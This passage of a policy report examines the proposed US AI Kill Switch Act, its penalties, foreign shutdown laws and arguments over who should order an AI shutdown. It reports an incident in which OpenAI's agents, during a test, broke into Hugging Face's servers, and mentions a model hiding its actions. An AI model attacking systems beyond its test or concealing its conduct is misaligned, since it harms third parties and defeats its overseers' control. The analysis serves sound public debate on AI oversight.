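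5. The department verifies this, for example by inspecting the company's premises.

The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

Fines would reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Even the higher fine, $7.3 billion over a year, could be too low to deter the largest developers, because a company that earns more than that from a model would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay for refusing. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more to such a company than the fine.

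The bill requires developers to obey a shutdown order but does not require the Secretary to act. It also does not provide for compensation if the Secretary shuts down a sound model. The developer and any hospital that had relied on the model would bear the loss.

### Whether the bill would have reached the July incident

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But Lieu's copy of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so the drafters probably did not have the incident in mind. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would have applied, since the incident began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

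Being unreleased probably does not exempt the model. The bill applies its revenue test to a company's earnings from "such technology". If that phrase meant one particular model, every new model would escape the law until the January after its release, however dangerous it was. It makes more sense to read the bill as covering OpenAI because of the products it already sells, and then applying to any sufficiently expensive model it runs. The research model behind most of the attack would still have to pass the $100 million test.

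The exclusion for testing is a bigger problem. OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a structured test throughout. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court could side with OpenAI. Congress could prevent this by excluding only conduct that stays within the test environment. The incident would then fit the definition of loss of control, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack another company.

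Even with that change, the bill would probably not have stopped the attack. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI linked its agents to it, so its report would have been due by 4 August. If the alert on 27 June had counted as awareness, the deadline would have been 12 July, during the attack.

The bill could have helped more with the shutdown that followed, in which OpenAI at first missed one version of the model. The bill would have required the department to verify the shutdown, although an outside inspector might have missed the same version.

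### Other bills and laws

The proposals differ mainly in who would hold the right to order a stop:

| Measure | Who could order a stop | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | The Secretary of Homeland Security | In committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act, US Senate | The developer | Fast passage failed on 16 September 2026 |
| SB 1047, California | The developer, under conditions set in advance | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
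| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | Law since 2024, with duties taking effect in stages |
| Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, South Korea | The head of any central government agency | Law |
| Law on Artificial Intelligence, Vietnam | State agencies, with a separate duty on companies | In force since March 2026 |

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can block. Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and software that doctors use for prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks instead, but Kennedy refused. The bill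 would require companies to have a switch but let them decide whether to use it, so it avoids most objections to government control. It would not have changed OpenAI's decision to let its test continue in June.

SB 1047 also left the decision with the developer. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model's training, the model itself and every derivative under their control. They would have had to describe in advance when they would do this and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. The same objection applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which also selects models by cost.

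Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in a stop button or something similar that brings the system to a safe state. Another article requires organisations using such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Perez points out that these organisations check the system against the provider's instructions and may have no independent way to discover the danger. Public authorities can order companies to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but may not press the stop button themselves. The European Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

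Under South Korea's law, the head of any central agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Whoever receives the order must comply unless they have good cause not to. The law does not specify which agency should act first. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can also require a suspension.

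Laws on shutting down AI systems are rare. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven, only three of which apply to a system in operation. Britain had no binding AI statute in July 2026. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither law lets an official stop a model in response.

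*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another American proposal, a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the federal government block unsafe models before release and would override state AI laws. The power to block a release would not help with a model that became dangerous during internal testing.

Ten cosponsors, including a second Republican, joined Lieu's bill in September and October, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, someone will have to introduce it again.

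Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is four votes short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. AP reports that President Trump has resisted measures that could hold back the industry. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, sees bipartisan support for mandatory kill switches but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

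### Arguments over a government switch

A developer usually knows more than anyone else about what its model can do, but it loses revenue when it stops the model, so it may wait too long if it alone decides. One supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lieu, says that no current law guarantees that developers can shut down a malfunctioning system. Another supporter predicts that developers who can stop their agents will win customers from those who can't. If that is right, companies have a commercial reason to build switches, but not necessarily to use them when the public is at risk and their customers are happy.

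A government can also compel companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. After the Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. One participant recalled that the group couldn't force its members to do anything, because they would have quit. A runaway agent that uses several companies' services could require a similar joint effort, with less time to negotiate. The AI Kill Switch Act would only partly solve this problem, because its orders go to the company behind the model, not to the other companies whose servers the agent uses.

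The most basic objection is that nobody has said clearly enough when a shutdown is justified. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and on what grounds. For example, the bill's definition of loss of control, read literally, would include a hospital's purchasing agent that runs on a covered model and begins to buy from unapproved suppliers, because the hospital did not intend that goal. A developer with millions of users might have to report such cases every day, and the Secretary could choose to act on any of them.

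The bill requires an order to be proportionate, so the Secretary could suspend one account and leave everyone else's access alone. A minimum level of severity would limit the power more firmly. South Korea requires imminent harm to lives or bodies, but that test would not cover a system that is hiding its actions before anyone is in danger. Congress could instead allow officials to restrict a model on early evidence of concealment but to shut it down only when serious harm is likely.

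Shutting down a covered model could harm services at any organisation that uses it, a concern that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises for businesses. The bill would have the Secretary consider requiring developers to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. That would work if the fault were only in the newest version. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI shutdown, with a different minimum for each sector. The hospital, for example, might need enough staff and stock to buy essential supplies by hand for two weeks. Preparing for this costs money even if there is never a shutdown, but it would also protect patients from an ordinary outage.

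Attackers might try to capture the switch or forge an order. The bill reduces this danger by having the department send orders to companies instead of controlling their models remotely, which gives each company a chance to check that an order is genuine. Requiring several officials to approve an order would reduce it further. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of obtaining any one official's key in a year, and each official has a 5% chance of being out of reach in an emergency. If these events are independent, the risks are:

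| Keys needed | An attacker can order a shutdown | Officials can't order one in time |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 1% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Requiring two of three keys reduces both risks compared with a single key, while requiring all three makes a real emergency harder to handle. The advantage of the two-key rule would shrink if one break-in could expose every key, just as extra monitors help less when they share a blind spot. The officials holding the keys should therefore work for different institutions, which would also make it harder for one department to misuse the power.

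Some researchers have proposed building the control into computer chips, which would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their authorisation. Whoever renewed the authorisations could then stop a model by not renewing them, without having to send a shutdown order. A fault in the renewal system could stop safe models as well as dangerous ones.

A government could abuse a shutdown power, for example to punish a developer that had criticised it or to disable a service its opponents relied on. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress on every order and allow court review, but its orders would have no expiry date and no conditions for restarting the model. Perez proposes that each order state its reasons and lapse after a short time unless officials show again that it is necessary. The order should also specify the conditions for restarting the model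 and who would certify that the developer had met them.

Short time limits on shutdown orders suit the first days of an emergency better than a long repair. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two fatal crashes, and lifted the order 616 days later, once they had specified the repairs each aircraft needed. If the order had expired every 14 days, they would have had to renew it more than 40 times, and the renewals would probably have become a formality. A law could reserve short orders for emergencies. For anything longer, it could require a full hearing in which the developer has the right to present its own evidence.

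Court review may not protect a developer if officials can issue the same order again. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew it and issued a second order with the same effect. Deepwater permits fell by about 71%, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A shutdown law could require new evidence before officials replace an order that a court has blocked.
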